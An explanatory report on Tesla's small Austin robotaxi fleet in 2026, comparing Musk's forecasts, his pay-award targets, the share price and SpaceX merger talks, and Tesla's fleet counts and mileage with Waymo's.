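# Tesla's share price and its small Austin robotaxi fleet in 2026

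## What did Tesla promise, and what did it launch in Austin?

Tesla is an American electric car maker whose chief executive is Elon Musk. Since June 2025 it has run a self-driving taxi service, which began in Austin, Texas. In mid-2026 investors valued the company at well over a trillion dollars, largely because they hoped driverless taxis would become an enormous business. Tesla then had a few dozen driverless cars carrying passengers in Texas, while its main rival, Waymo, had several hundred.

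A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Tesla's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 3,752,431,984 shares on 23 January 2026. At a share price of $400, Tesla would be worth about $1.5 trillion, and each $1 rise in the price adds about $3.75 billion. Analysts at banks and brokers publish price targets, the share prices they expect, usually about a year ahead.

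### Who is in the car

A robotaxi is a car that drives itself and carries paying passengers. Tesla calls its service "Robotaxi", with a capital R, but the service doesn't always match that definition, because Tesla uses its driving software in several arrangements that differ mainly in where a human sits.

Tesla owners can buy Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system. The software steers, brakes and follows a route, while the owner sits behind the wheel and must watch the road. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, states in a footnote that the product "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

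On a ride with a safety monitor, nobody sits behind the wheel, but a Tesla employee rides along and can stop the car. In Austin, the monitor usually sits in the front passenger seat. Tesla calls a ride "unsupervised" when no employee is in the car, though staff may still help remotely. EVMagz (2025), a small trade site, described Tesla employees supporting the first Austin cars this way, and removing the monitor does not by itself end that support.

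Whether a robotaxi has an employee on board matters for the business as well as for safety. When a monitor rides along, Tesla still pays the wage that a driverless taxi is supposed to save. These rides test the technology, but investors can learn little from them about profit.

Tesla also uses the Robotaxi name in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those cars are not robotaxis in the ordinary sense because an employee sits in the driver's seat of each one. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, blamed this on Tesla's reluctance to give California's regulator the data it demands from companies running more automated cars.

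A company's registered fleet in Texas consists of the vehicles that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles lists as authorised to run without a driver. Its active fleet, meaning the vehicles people have seen carrying passengers in a given period, can be far smaller.

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its cars combine cameras with radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras and on software that has learned to drive from large amounts of recorded driving, although Musk's 2016 plan still listed radar and sonar among the hardware for self-driving. Whether cameras are enough is disputed, but the choice is commercially important to all of Musk's forecasts because Tesla's customers already own cars fitted with them. If those cars lacked only the software, Tesla could in principle turn a very large number of private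 cars into taxis without building new ones.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, proposed that owners could send their cars to join a shared Tesla fleet by tapping a button in a phone app. Each car would earn money while its owner was at work or on holiday. Musk reasoned that most cars are in use for only 5% to 10% of the day, so the income could offset the monthly loan or lease payment and sometimes exceed it. Tesla would run its own cars only in cities where customers' cars could not meet demand.

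Musk's plan set no date for this. He said it depended on regulators, whom he expected to want about 6 billion miles of driving first, and wrote that Tesla's cars were then gathering just over 3 million miles a day. At that rate, reaching 6 billion miles would take about five and a half years, though a growing fleet would take less time. Electrek (2016), a news site on electric cars, estimated from Musk's earlier statements that approval was two to three years away. Musk did set deadlines in other statements, both around the time of the plan and later.

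Two of the later forecasts come from Tesla's earnings call on 23 July 2025. MarketBeat (2025) transcribed the call, and Mathews (2025) reported on it for Fortune in *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*. Both forecasts appear below with the best known of the others.

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; the first paying passengers rode in June 2025 |
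| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June 2025 | The service opened on 22 June 2025, with safety monitors |
| July 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | At the end of 2025 Tesla served Austin, with safety monitors, and the Bay Area, with drivers |
| July 2025 | Owners able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026 | In October 2026 Tesla gave a new date, the second quarter of 2027 |
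| September 2025 | No safety driver by the end of 2025 | The first public rides without a monitor came on 22 January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of 2026 | By mid-November 2026, unsupervised service in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida |

Musk usually attached a condition. In 2019 he said that regulators would not approve the cars everywhere, and that it might take a year and three months. On the July 2025 call he described reaching half the population as a goal "subject to regulatory approvals", and said Tesla would probably be technically able to do it. Regulatory approval doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because Tesla was already running its service in Austin, and employees were still riding in the cars there at the end of the year.

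The table also shows that Musk's 2025 forecasts of when something would first happen were close, but his forecasts of scale were much further off. The Austin service opened in the month he had named, though with monitors, and the monitors left the first few cars about three weeks after his date. But Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020, when he had expected over a million. At the end of 2025 it offered rides in two metropolitan areas, with an employee on board, when he had expected driverless rides for half the population. The errors of scale matter more for valuing the shares, because a handful of taxis earns almost nothing whether or not it arrives on time.

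Tesla has also delayed and narrowed its plan for owners' cars. In 2016 Musk wrote of summoning a Tesla "from pretty much anywhere" and sleeping on the way. Lambert reported that on the earnings call of 21 October 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars, almost eleven years after Musk's description. Elluswamy described owners adding their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages, which Lambert took to mean that a car would drive itself only inside the zones where Robotaxi already operates. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, noted that the first cars to join would be Model Ys, Tesla's mid-sized SUV, and that Tesla had yet to explain the earnings or the insurance.

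### The launch, June 2025 to July 2026

Tesla opened the service in Austin on Sunday 22 June 2025. KSL's *Tesla shares soar after first robotaxi rides hit the road in Austin*, a Reuters story, put the fleet at about ten cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat. Tesla invited the passengers, who paid a flat $4.20 and could travel only within a limited zone. A month later, EVMagz put the fleet at up to 20 Model Ys. The two figures are compatible because the first is an estimate for the opening weekend and the second is a ceiling for the initial fleet.

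The shares rose 10% the next day. KSL calculated that the gain, if it held, would add nearly $100 billion to a market value of about $1 trillion. Ten cars charging $4.20 a ride can't be worth that much, so investors must have been revising their view of what the ten cars might lead to. They were already paying a lot for Tesla's prospects, at nearly 149 times the profit per share that analysts expected for the coming year, compared with 31.6 times for Microsoft and 9.3 times for Ford.

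On the July call, Musk predicted that the service areas and fleet would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". The monitors stayed for the rest of 2025. In December, Musk announced that Tesla was testing cars with nobody inside. On 22 January 2026, the company began offering the public rides without a monitor (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026). Elluswamy wrote that "a few" cars in the fleet would run this way. The January date, seven months after the launch, is the better one for the start of a Tesla service without staff on board.

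Tesla opened unsupervised service in Dallas and Houston on 18 April 2026. It then expanded outside Texas for the first time, starting in Miami on 3 July and in Orlando and Tampa on 21 July. Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026), written in September, lists these five cities and Austin. Until then, passengers had ridden in Model Ys. That month Tesla added the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, at first only in Austin.

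A list of cities makes the service look somewhat larger than it is. In Miami, according to Lambert, the zone covered mostly West Miami and a strip toward Doral and Sweetwater, and the zones in Orlando and Tampa were similarly small. Inside them the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely avoided highways. A company can enter a city with a handful of cars in a few neighbourhoods, so the number of cities can grow much faster than the number of rides. Musk's July 2025 forecast of the population within reach of the service has the same weakness, because those people can't necessarily get a car when they want one.

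### The million robotaxis in Musk's pay award

On 6 November 2025, between the launch and the first unsupervised rides, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk that includes a robotaxi target. Of the votes cast for or against, 77% were in favour. The agreement is attached to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator.

Musk can earn up to 423,743,904 shares in twelve equal blocks over ten years from 3 September 2025. Each block has a market-value milestone. The first is $2.0 trillion, the next nine rise in steps of $0.5 trillion to $6.5 trillion, and the last two are $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Tesla's average market value must reach the milestone over both the previous six months and the previous thirty days. On the January 2026 share count, $2 trillion is about $533 a share, which the stock had never reached by July 2026.

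Each block also requires operating goals, of which there are twelve. Any one of them will do for the first block, any two for the second, and so on up to all twelve for the last. Eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA (roughly, profit before interest, tax, depreciation and pay in shares), from $50 billion to $400 billion over four quarters. The $400 billion level appears three times, and Tesla must reach it in three separate years. The other four concern products:

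- 20 million Tesla vehicles delivered
- 10 million active FSD subscriptions
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

To meet the last of these, Tesla must average at least one million robotaxis a day over three consecutive months, all operated commercially "by or on behalf of the Company" as part of a transport service. The words "on behalf of" seem to allow customers' cars. A vehicle qualifies if it uses FSD and offers rides "without a human driver in the vehicle". It is not obvious from that wording whether a car with a safety monitor in the passenger seat would qualify, and the board, or a committee of it, makes the final decision on interpretation. The deadline is September 2035, whereas Musk had expected a million robotaxis in 2020.

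Musk could collect eleven of the twelve blocks of pay without a million robotaxis if Tesla met every other goal, including the three years at $400 billion, because any eleven goals suffice for the eleventh block. Only the final block, at $8.5 trillion, normally requires them. But if events outside Tesla's control, such as a law restricting robotaxis, substantially hinder one of the newer product goals, then from September 2028 Musk can earn blocks without the required number of operating goals. Tesla's average market value over a full year would then also have to reach the milestone.

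The award also complicates calculating Tesla's market value. Under the agreement, Tesla issues all the shares to Musk at the outset as restricted stock, which he forfeits if he misses the milestones, so the January 2026 count of 3.75 billion shares very probably includes them. At $400 a share, Tesla's market value is $1.5 trillion with those shares and about $1.33 trillion without them.

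## Was Tesla's stock at a record in July 2026?

Tesla's stock closed below its record on every trading day of July 2026. The record close, $489.88, was on 16 December 2025. On 29 July the shares closed at $298.32, which was 39% below the record and the lowest close in the 52 weeks to 23 November 2026. Both prices come from Dow Jones market data in Morningstar's *Tesla Up Nearly 13%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026).

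Some accounts put the record at about $498, which is the highest price during a trading day, not the price at the close. The German market report *Tesla-Aktie stürzt ab* (2026) gives the peak as $498.83, also in December 2025.

Robotaxis did contribute to the December rally. According to CNBC's *Tesla stock hits record as Wall Street rallies around robotaxi hype* (2025), the shares were helped that week by Musk's statement that Tesla had been testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. MSNBC's *Tesla stock closes at record as investors rally around Musk's robotaxi hype* noted that the stock had lost 36% in the first quarter of 2025 but was up 21% for the year by the day of the record. The claim of a record in mid-2026 may come from misdating this rally by half a year.

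Tesla's share price fell as its robotaxi service expanded. The shares set their record about five weeks before members of the public first took Tesla robotaxi rides without an employee on board. By the low of 29 July 2026, Tesla was offering those rides in six cities.

No later price comes close to the record. Profitbridge's *Tesla* (2026), a copy of a long-run price table, gives $451.67 as the high for 2026 up to 12 June. On 23 November, Morningstar still dated the all-time closing high to December 2025, and the highest price reported in the next two weeks was about $425.

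### From January to the July results

Tesla's shares ended 2025 at about $450, based on Morningstar's calculation that a price of $390.52 was down 13.16% for the year. From then until 12 June 2026, they ranged from $343.25 to $451.67 and averaged about $406.

Tesla's share price swung widely in early summer. Trading Economics' *Tesla Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026) recorded a price of $380.12 on 23 June, down 12% in four weeks, so the shares must have stood at about $433 in late May. By 1 July they were back up to $427.10, still 13% below the record, but then they fell again. Veiga (2026) reports in *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit* that the stock was down just under 17% for the year when Tesla published its second-quarter results on 22 July, which puts it at about $374.

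The stock fell despite good news from the car business. Early in July, Tesla reported that it had delivered 480,216 cars in the second quarter, 25% more than a year earlier and more than analysts had expected. Veiga attributed the recovery partly to cheaper versions of the Model Y and Model 3, lower leasing and loan costs in Europe, and high fuel prices there because of the Iran war. None of these has much to do with self-driving, so investors who owned the shares for the robotaxis learned little from the delivery figures, except that Tesla had more money coming in to fund the robotaxis.

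### The second-quarter results

Tesla's revenue rose 26% to $28.24 billion, above a forecast of $26.42 billion. Adjusted earnings, which leave out certain items, were 33 cents a share, below the 53 cents analysts had expected. Without the adjustments, Tesla earned $1.11 billion, or 32 cents a share.

Much of the money went to research and development. Tesla spent $2.37 billion on it in the quarter, about 49%, or roughly $780 million, more than a year before. The earnings shortfall of 20 cents a share comes to about $700 million, using the share count implied by Tesla's earnings figures. Although the two sums are similar, the increase in research spending does not necessarily explain the whole shortfall, because analysts must have expected some increase and the research figure is before tax.

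Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, also told analysts that capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as factories and computers, would exceed $25 billion in 2026 and keep growing for another two to three years. Tesla pays the cash upfront, but accountants spread the cost over later years, so most of this spending had not yet reduced Tesla's profit. Taneja said the money would go toward a larger robotaxi fleet, computing for AI, and production capacity for products including Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Shareholders were therefore learning more about the robotaxi business's costs than its future earnings. Tesla's executives didn't say how many robotaxis they would deploy or when, and Musk stressed caution.

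Tesla's shares initially fell 4.1% in after-hours trading on 22 July, Veiga reported. The next day they closed at $320, their lowest since the previous August, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stock Down, Tesla EV Market Share Up* (2026). They had fallen about 14% in one session, from about $374.

CleanTechnica attributed the drop to several disappointments, including 22,000 unsold vehicles so far that year and Musk's progress report on robotaxis, which came after a series of missed promises. This is plausible, because if investors had cared only about the missed earnings forecast, which they could read immediately, most of the fall should have come sooner. But after-hours trading is thin and often predicts the next day's price poorly. Investors also heard the capital spending plans and the robotaxi remarks on the same call, so we can't tell from the share price alone how much each contributed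 to the fall.

By noon on 24 July the shares were in the $310s, and on 29 July they reached their low, having lost about a fifth of their value since the results. On 21 August they rose 5% to $362.67, as the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *特斯拉股价上涨5%，报362.670美元/股，总市值报1.43万亿美元* (2026). That was within about 3% of the price before the results. In September, when the Cybercab began carrying passengers, the shares fell 3.57%.

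### The SpaceX merger talks

From October, Tesla's share price also reflected a possible deal with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and gone public in June. On SpaceX's earnings call of 20 October, Musk called a merger with Tesla "a good idea" and said that both boards had formed special committees to explore one. Musk sat on neither committee because of his conflicts of interest. *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the talks and how they ended.

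News of a possible takeover tends to lift the target's shares, because a buyer usually has to offer more than the market price to win shareholders over, and traders bid the shares up toward the offer they expect. SpaceX had good reason to expect to pay a high price for Tesla. Musk controlled more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth at Tesla, where the deal needed a majority of all outstanding shares, so a shareholder who didn't vote would in effect have voted against it.

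Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Tesla's shares rose nearly 14% after Musk confirmed the talks. That rise took about six weeks. Turner (2026), in *Tesla Shareholder Meeting*, gave the same gain on 3 December, when the stock was at about $425. The shares rose much less on the first day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Surges 3.6%, Adding Roughly $50 Billion in One Session* (2026) showed them at $387.31 on the afternoon of 21 October, up from $373.71.

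Tesla held its own earnings call on 21 October, so the gains of the following days reflect both merger hopes and the response to its results. The stock closed at $407 in late October (Phillips, 2026, *Tesla Closed Up 4% at $407*) and traded at about $414 on 2 November. By Friday 20 November it had fallen to $345.82, at the end of what Morningstar called the worst week for technology stocks since 2020. That was 7% below its price before Musk confirmed the talks a month earlier.

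All of the 14% gain therefore came in the last two weeks. On the morning of 23 November the shares jumped by almost 13%. On 27 November they rose more than 5% and closed at $400. The News International's *Tesla stock hits major milestone amid SpaceX merger talks* (2026) connected this rise with reports that the merger talks with SpaceX were advanced. The shares gained another 3.43% on 30 November and closed at $413.73, after the Wall Street Journal wrote about a possible all-stock merger (EconoTimes, *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement*, 2026).

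The rally made the merger harder to agree on. Tesla had gained nearly 14% since 20 October, while SpaceX had lost about 6%. If SpaceX had paid with its own shares, it would have needed about 21% more of them for each Tesla share, before adding any premium. Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, called it "basically a math problem", saying the stock had already risen about 15% and SpaceX would have had to pay a premium of 20% to 30% on top. Tesla was also expensive by ordinary measures. Turner put it at roughly 195 times the profit expected over the next twelve months, compared with about 18 times for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

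Observers disagreed about the price Tesla's shareholders would accept. Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research thought most would take $450 a share and probably even $425. The analyst Dan Ives wrote afterwards that a deal had required more than $475. Stuart Pearson of Oxcap believed SpaceX would overpay at anything close to the market price.

On Monday 7 December the two companies called off the talks. Associated Press' *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks after failing to agree* (2026) reported that they could not agree on terms, including a valuation. Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All* reported that Tesla's shares fell more than 11% that morning and were at one point down 12.5% from Friday. Both figures are intraday. Friday's close was about $411, based on the premarket prices in Шафирко's *Акции Tesla падают в цене на предторгах после отказа от слияния* (2026). A 12.5% fall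 takes the stock to about $359, below the $373.71 where it stood before Musk confirmed the talks.

A simple model gives an idea of how much of the price was a bet on the merger. Suppose that the shares are worth *D* if the deal happens and *S* if it doesn't, and that investors give the deal a probability *p*. The market price should then be about

*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *S*.

This calculation uses $411 as the price on 4 December and $359 as *S*. Turner reported that Wall Street expected a premium of about 15%, which meant an offer of about $489. Using $489 as *D* gives an implied probability of about 40%, and using Nelson's $450 gives about 57%. Phillips had reported a Wall Street estimate of 52% in late October, so these results are at least reasonable.

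By this estimate, about $51 of the $411 share price, or an eighth, depended on the deal. That is roughly $200 billion for the whole company. The estimate is rough because $359 may be the wrong value for *S*. SpaceX's committee had studied Tesla closely and would not pay its asking price, which could have led investors to think less of Tesla. In that case, the drop was larger than the lost premium, but it was smaller if some investors still expected the talks to resume.

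Either way, Tesla's share prices in late November and early December are poor evidence of what investors thought about robotaxis. The 20 October price of $373.71 is better evidence, but still imperfect, because Turner noted that the market had been speculating about a merger for months.

### Why the reported market values don't match

MSNBC reported that Tesla was worth $1.63 trillion at its record close of $489.88. On 2 November 2026, 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉股价上涨3.5% 创7月中旬以来新高* (2026) reported a market value of $1.64 trillion at a share price of $413.93. If both figures are correct, Tesla was worth slightly more in November than at its record close, although its share price was 16% lower.

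The two reported market values are based on different share counts. Dividing each value by the share price gives the count used. The last column of the table uses 3.75 billion shares throughout, the count in Tesla's annual report for January 2026.

| Date | Share price | Reported market value | Implied number of shares | Value on the January 2026 count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 December 2025 | $489.88 | $1.63 trillion | 3.33 billion | $1.84 trillion |
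| 21 August 2026 | $362.67 | $1.43 trillion | 3.94 billion | $1.36 trillion |
| 2 November 2026 | $413.93 | $1.64 trillion | 3.96 billion | $1.55 trillion |
| 4 December 2026 | about $411 | $1.62 trillion | 3.94 billion | $1.54 trillion |

The roughly 424 million restricted shares in Musk's 2025 pay award account for most of the difference. Without them, the January count drops to about 3.33 billion, which at $489.88 a share gives MSNBC's figure of $1.63 trillion. That figure almost certainly excludes the award, while the values from August onward very probably include it.

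A gap of about 200 million shares remains. The 2026 values imply about 3.95 billion shares, compared with 3.75 billion in January, and rounding can explain only about 14 million of the difference. Tesla may have issued new shares during the year, for example to people exercising stock options, but the news reports give only market values, not share counts, so the cause is uncertain.

The share price, or a market value based on a constant share count, is safer for comparisons over time. Using the January count, Tesla's value fell from $1.84 trillion at the record to $1.55 trillion on 2 November. The count also affects the share price needed to reach the $2 trillion milestone in Musk's award. With 3.95 billion shares, Tesla would reach it at about $506 a share instead of $533. Both prices are above the December 2025 peak of $498.83.

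## How many driverless cars did Tesla have in July 2026, and how many had Waymo?

In late July 2026, Tesla had roughly 30 cars in Texas carrying passengers with no employee on board. Waymo had about 300 cars in Austin alone and about 3,000 across the United States. Tesla's number is much less certain than Waymo's. Between May and July, published counts of Tesla's driverless cars ranged from 14 to 96, mostly because some counts covered cars with permission to run, others covered cars that had recently given rides, and others apparently covered every car ever spotted.

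### How people count robotaxis

Tesla reports miles rather than the number of cars. In May, Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026) noted that Tesla had announced an increase in fully driverless cars in Austin without saying how many there were. Musk predicted 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 and later cut that forecast to about 60, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*.

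Waymo discloses more than Tesla, but its mileage figures are always somewhat old because it publishes them about three months after each quarter ends (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026). At the end of April, Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) put Waymo's Austin total at 10.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's later figures imply almost 16 million by the end of March, so the 10.7 million was probably the total for the end of 2025.

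Texas has also had an official list of commercial driverless cars since 28 May 2026. Under a law passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. According to *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' guide to the rules, the company vouches for its own cars by acknowledging a statement that they can obey traffic law, carry a recording device and insurance, and can reach a safe state if the driving system fails. Once the department approves the application, the company itself adds cars to its list and deletes them. Texas had previously required little more than cameras, insurance and the ability to follow traffic laws, according to a Bloomberg report on the first figures, republished in Insurance Journal (2026).

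The registry lists individual vehicles, so the number of registered cars is hard to misread. Platform Aeronaut's *Methodology* describes a project that regularly copies the list and records each car's identification number, model year, make and model. But a company can register a car and leave it parked, and the registry doesn't show whether a car has carried anyone. It also leaves out Florida and California. It is also unclear whether Tesla has to register a car that runs only with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, since the rules apply to driving "without a human driver".

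Robotaxi Tracker, which tries to measure what the registry can't, relies on volunteers to send in the licence plate and a photograph of each robotaxi they spot. Administrators check each submission before adding the car. According to its *Methodology*, the tracker separates cars that give public rides from test cars, and its totals may be well below the real fleet because they leave out cars that nobody has reported. Its coverage of Waymo is patchy, so it uses company and press figures for the growth of Waymo's fleet.

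The site produces several counts of Tesla's cars. One is a running list of every car that volunteers have found, which can be too high because a car stays on it after Tesla stops using it. Another is the number of cars volunteers have seen in the past seven days, which is closer to the active fleet. It can be too low, especially in a city with two or three cars, where it's hard to tell whether a week with few sightings means the cars were driving less or the volunteers were looking less.

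Robotaxi Tracker also estimates the active fleet from waiting times. Its software checks Tesla's app from fixed points around the city and records how many minutes away the nearest car is. It then calculates the smallest number of cars that could produce all those waits at once. For instance, if two distant points both show a car three minutes away, there must be at least two cars. This method doesn't need photographs, but it misses cars that are charging or offline.

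### Why the counts of Tesla's fleet differ

These are the main counts from May to July.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla cars | Kind of count | Counted by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 12 May | About 50 in Austin | In service, with or without a monitor | City officials |
| 13 May | 39 in Texas, 27 of them in Austin | Unsupervised cars on the tracker's list | Robotaxi Tracker |
| Week to 26 May | 20 in Texas, 14 of them in Austin | Unsupervised cars seen with passengers | Robotaxi Tracker |
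| 28 May | 42 in Texas | Registered fleet | Texas registry |
| 9 June | 59 in Texas | Registered fleet | Texas registry |
| Mid-June | 14 in Texas | Unsupervised cars seen in the past week | Robotaxi Tracker |
| 28 June | 84 in Texas | Very probably the registered fleet | A social media post |
| 23 July | About 30 in Texas | Unsupervised cars, method unstated | Press report |

The registered fleet doubled in a month, from 42 to 84. Between those two counts, Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), another Bloomberg report, put Tesla's entire robotaxi fleet at 59 cars on 9 June. Fewer cars than that were available to passengers. Electrek reported in mid-June that Robotaxi Tracker's volunteers had seen only 26 Teslas giving rides in Texas in the previous week, and 12 of those had a monitor on board.

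A social media post on 28 June gave the figure of 84 for Tesla, and JPMorgan cited it the next day alongside 640 for Waymo. Basenor's *84 Driverless Teslas Now Operating in Texas*, a post on a vendor's blog, treated all 84 as operating. The figure is much more likely to be a count of registered cars, because it is in line with the registry's earlier counts of 42 and 59, and the 640 is in line with Waymo's earlier figures of 577 on 28 May and "more than 600" on 9 June.

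Basenor suggested that Cybercabs accounted for the increase from the original 42 cars to 84. That would explain how Tesla could register dozens more cars without offering many more rides, since the Cybercab carried no members of the public until September.

In early June, Tesla had 14 active unsupervised cars in Austin, though some reports said about 20. Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026) gave both numbers for the city. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) shows that 20 was the total for three cities: 14 in Austin, 3 in Dallas and 3 in Houston.

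The late July figure of "about 30 in Austin" looks like the same mistake. Benzinga's *Tesla Could 'Eventually Drop a Bomb on Waymo,' Gene Munster Says* (2026) reported roughly 30 unsupervised cars on 23 July, but for Austin, Houston and Dallas together. Austin had about 70% of Tesla's unsupervised cars in both May counts, and at that share it would have had about 20 of the 30. The total probably leaves out cars in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, where Tesla had just opened.

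It is also hard to tell whether the fleet was growing or shrinking. Benzinga said it had shrunk to 30, which is true compared with the 39 of mid-May, but 30 is more than double the 14 of mid-June. EVXL also reported a fall, from 39 in mid-May to 20 in the week to 26 May. But on 29 May, the day after the Texas rules took effect, InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It’s Nowhere Near That* still reported 39 unsupervised cars on the same tracker. The 39 was apparently the running list and the 20 was the seven-day count, so the fleet may not have shrunk at all between them. The fall from 20 to 14 is more believable because both are seven-day counts, although six cars is a small change for a method that relies on volunteers.

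The highest counts come from a different tracker, which logs every car added to the fleet. Voronoi's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Fleet Is Nearly 100 Cars in One City* used it to count about 97 cars in Austin in April, ten months after the launch. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* cited what seems to be the same tool for a count of 96 on 19 July, and called all of them unsupervised. The 97 cars in April can't all have been unsupervised, because Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reported that month that only about a dozen of Tesla's cars were fully driverless. The total had barely changed by July, so it probably still included cars with monitors and cars that Tesla no longer used.

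### Waymo's fleet

Axios reported that Waymo had 300 vehicles in Austin in April, and city officials put the number at more than 250. By then, Waymo had run a commercial service there for just over a year and had expanded it from 40 square miles to 130. Passengers book through Uber's app, so Waymo did not have to attract its own customers.

Waymo also operated in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. If about 300 of its 640 cars registered in Texas were still in Austin at the end of June, the other three cities had about 340. Some of those may not have been giving rides, because Waymo, like Tesla, can register cars before it needs them. Waymo's Houston service was still limited in April and covered 23 square miles.

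The registry is a poor guide to how fast Tesla was catching up. Waymo had almost 14 times as many registered cars as Tesla on 28 May and less than 8 times as many a month later, but Tesla's active unsupervised fleet hadn't grown in that time. In Austin, where there are separate figures for cars in service, Waymo's 300 cars compare with perhaps 20 driverless Teslas in late July, a ratio of about 15 to 1.

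In early June, Electrek put Waymo's national fleet at about 3,000 robotaxis, with more than 500,000 paid trips a week. At 500,000 trips a week, each car would average about 24 a day. Benzinga's lower figure of more than 400,000 trips a week dates from earlier in the year. Waymo covered more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities and hoped to exceed a million paid trips a week by the end of 2026.

### Comparing the miles

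Mileage is the best measure for comparing the two companies, because both report it and parked cars don't add to it. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. Lambert reported that Waymo drove 50.7 million of those miles in the second quarter, or 3.90 million a week, including about 406,000 a week in Austin.

Tesla told investors on 22 July that it had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in total. This covers the six months since it first offered the public rides without a monitor. Waymo's 3.90 million miles a week come to about 23,200 miles an hour, day and night, so the time it needed to drive as far as Tesla had was

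380,000 ÷ 23,200 ≈ 16 hours.

In Austin alone, Waymo needed

380,000 ÷ 406,000 × 7 ≈ 6.6 days.

The two companies may count miles differently. Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) described Tesla's figure as the distance paying customers had travelled. Waymo counts every mile its cars drive without a human driver, including those driven empty to the next passenger. But even if half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have matched Tesla's total in about 33 hours.

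Waymo's national total of 271.3 million miles also appears to exclude newer markets such as Dallas and Houston. The mileage it publishes for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta already adds up to that total. Waymo's lead was therefore probably somewhat larger than calculated.

Tesla also publishes a much larger number, its total paid miles, which is easy to confuse with its unsupervised mileage. Customers had paid for about 2.4 million miles by the end of June, according to Tesla's second-quarter report (Juurikas, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*). By the earnings call three weeks later, the total was 2.5 million, a distance Waymo drives in about four and a half days. Tesla's total includes rides with a monitor in Texas and with a driver in the Bay Area. Only about 15% of the miles were unsupervised, and an employee was in the car for the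 other 2.1 million.

Juurikas noticed that growth in paid miles had slowed in the second quarter, and a shrinking fleet may be the reason. Electrek reported that the tracker's count of Tesla's total active fleet, including cars with monitors and drivers, had dropped from 165 to 34 by late May. According to EVXL, the Bay Area operation, once the bulk of the programme, was down to fewer than ten cars.

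Tesla's mileage is a rough check on the figure of 30 cars, since it doesn't depend on sightings. Waymo's 300 Austin cars drove 406,000 miles a week, or about 1,350 miles each. On the July call, Elluswamy said that Tesla's weekly unsupervised mileage was growing at a double-digit rate. If it had grown by 10% every week since 22 January, Tesla would have driven about 38,000 of its 380,000 miles in the last week. That would take 28 cars if each drove as much as a Waymo car. If it had grown by 20% a week, Tesla would have driven about 64,000 miles in the last week, which would take 47 cars.

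The growth can't have been that steady, and Tesla would have needed more cars if each one drove less than a Waymo. Still, the estimate roughly fits a fleet of about 30. If Tesla had been running 96 driverless cars in Austin, each would have covered at most 55 to 95 miles a day, compared with about 190 for a Waymo. That seems low for a service whose customers often couldn't find a free car.

### What a passenger got

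For most of the first half of 2026, Tesla's unsupervised cars drove only in a small part of south Austin, while cars with human monitors covered the rest of the service area. In early June, Tesla opened the whole area to unsupervised cars. It covered 245 square miles, almost twice the size of Waymo's, according to TechDefused's *Elon Musk promised robotaxis for half the US by year end*.

Tesla's Austin service has run around the clock since 11 December 2025, so its hours were not the problem. Before that, it closed from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m.

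Tesla's robotaxis were often hard to get. A Reuters reporter checked the app in Austin eight times a day for three weeks in April. The wait was longer than 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of the checks. No car was available on 27% of the checks, so a passenger could have booked a ride on at most 73% of attempts. The share of requests that ended in a completed ride may have been lower, because an offered car doesn't always come. In Houston, another Reuters reporter booked a car that was 13 minutes away, but the app later cancelled the ride. She looked for another for half an hour before calling an Uber.

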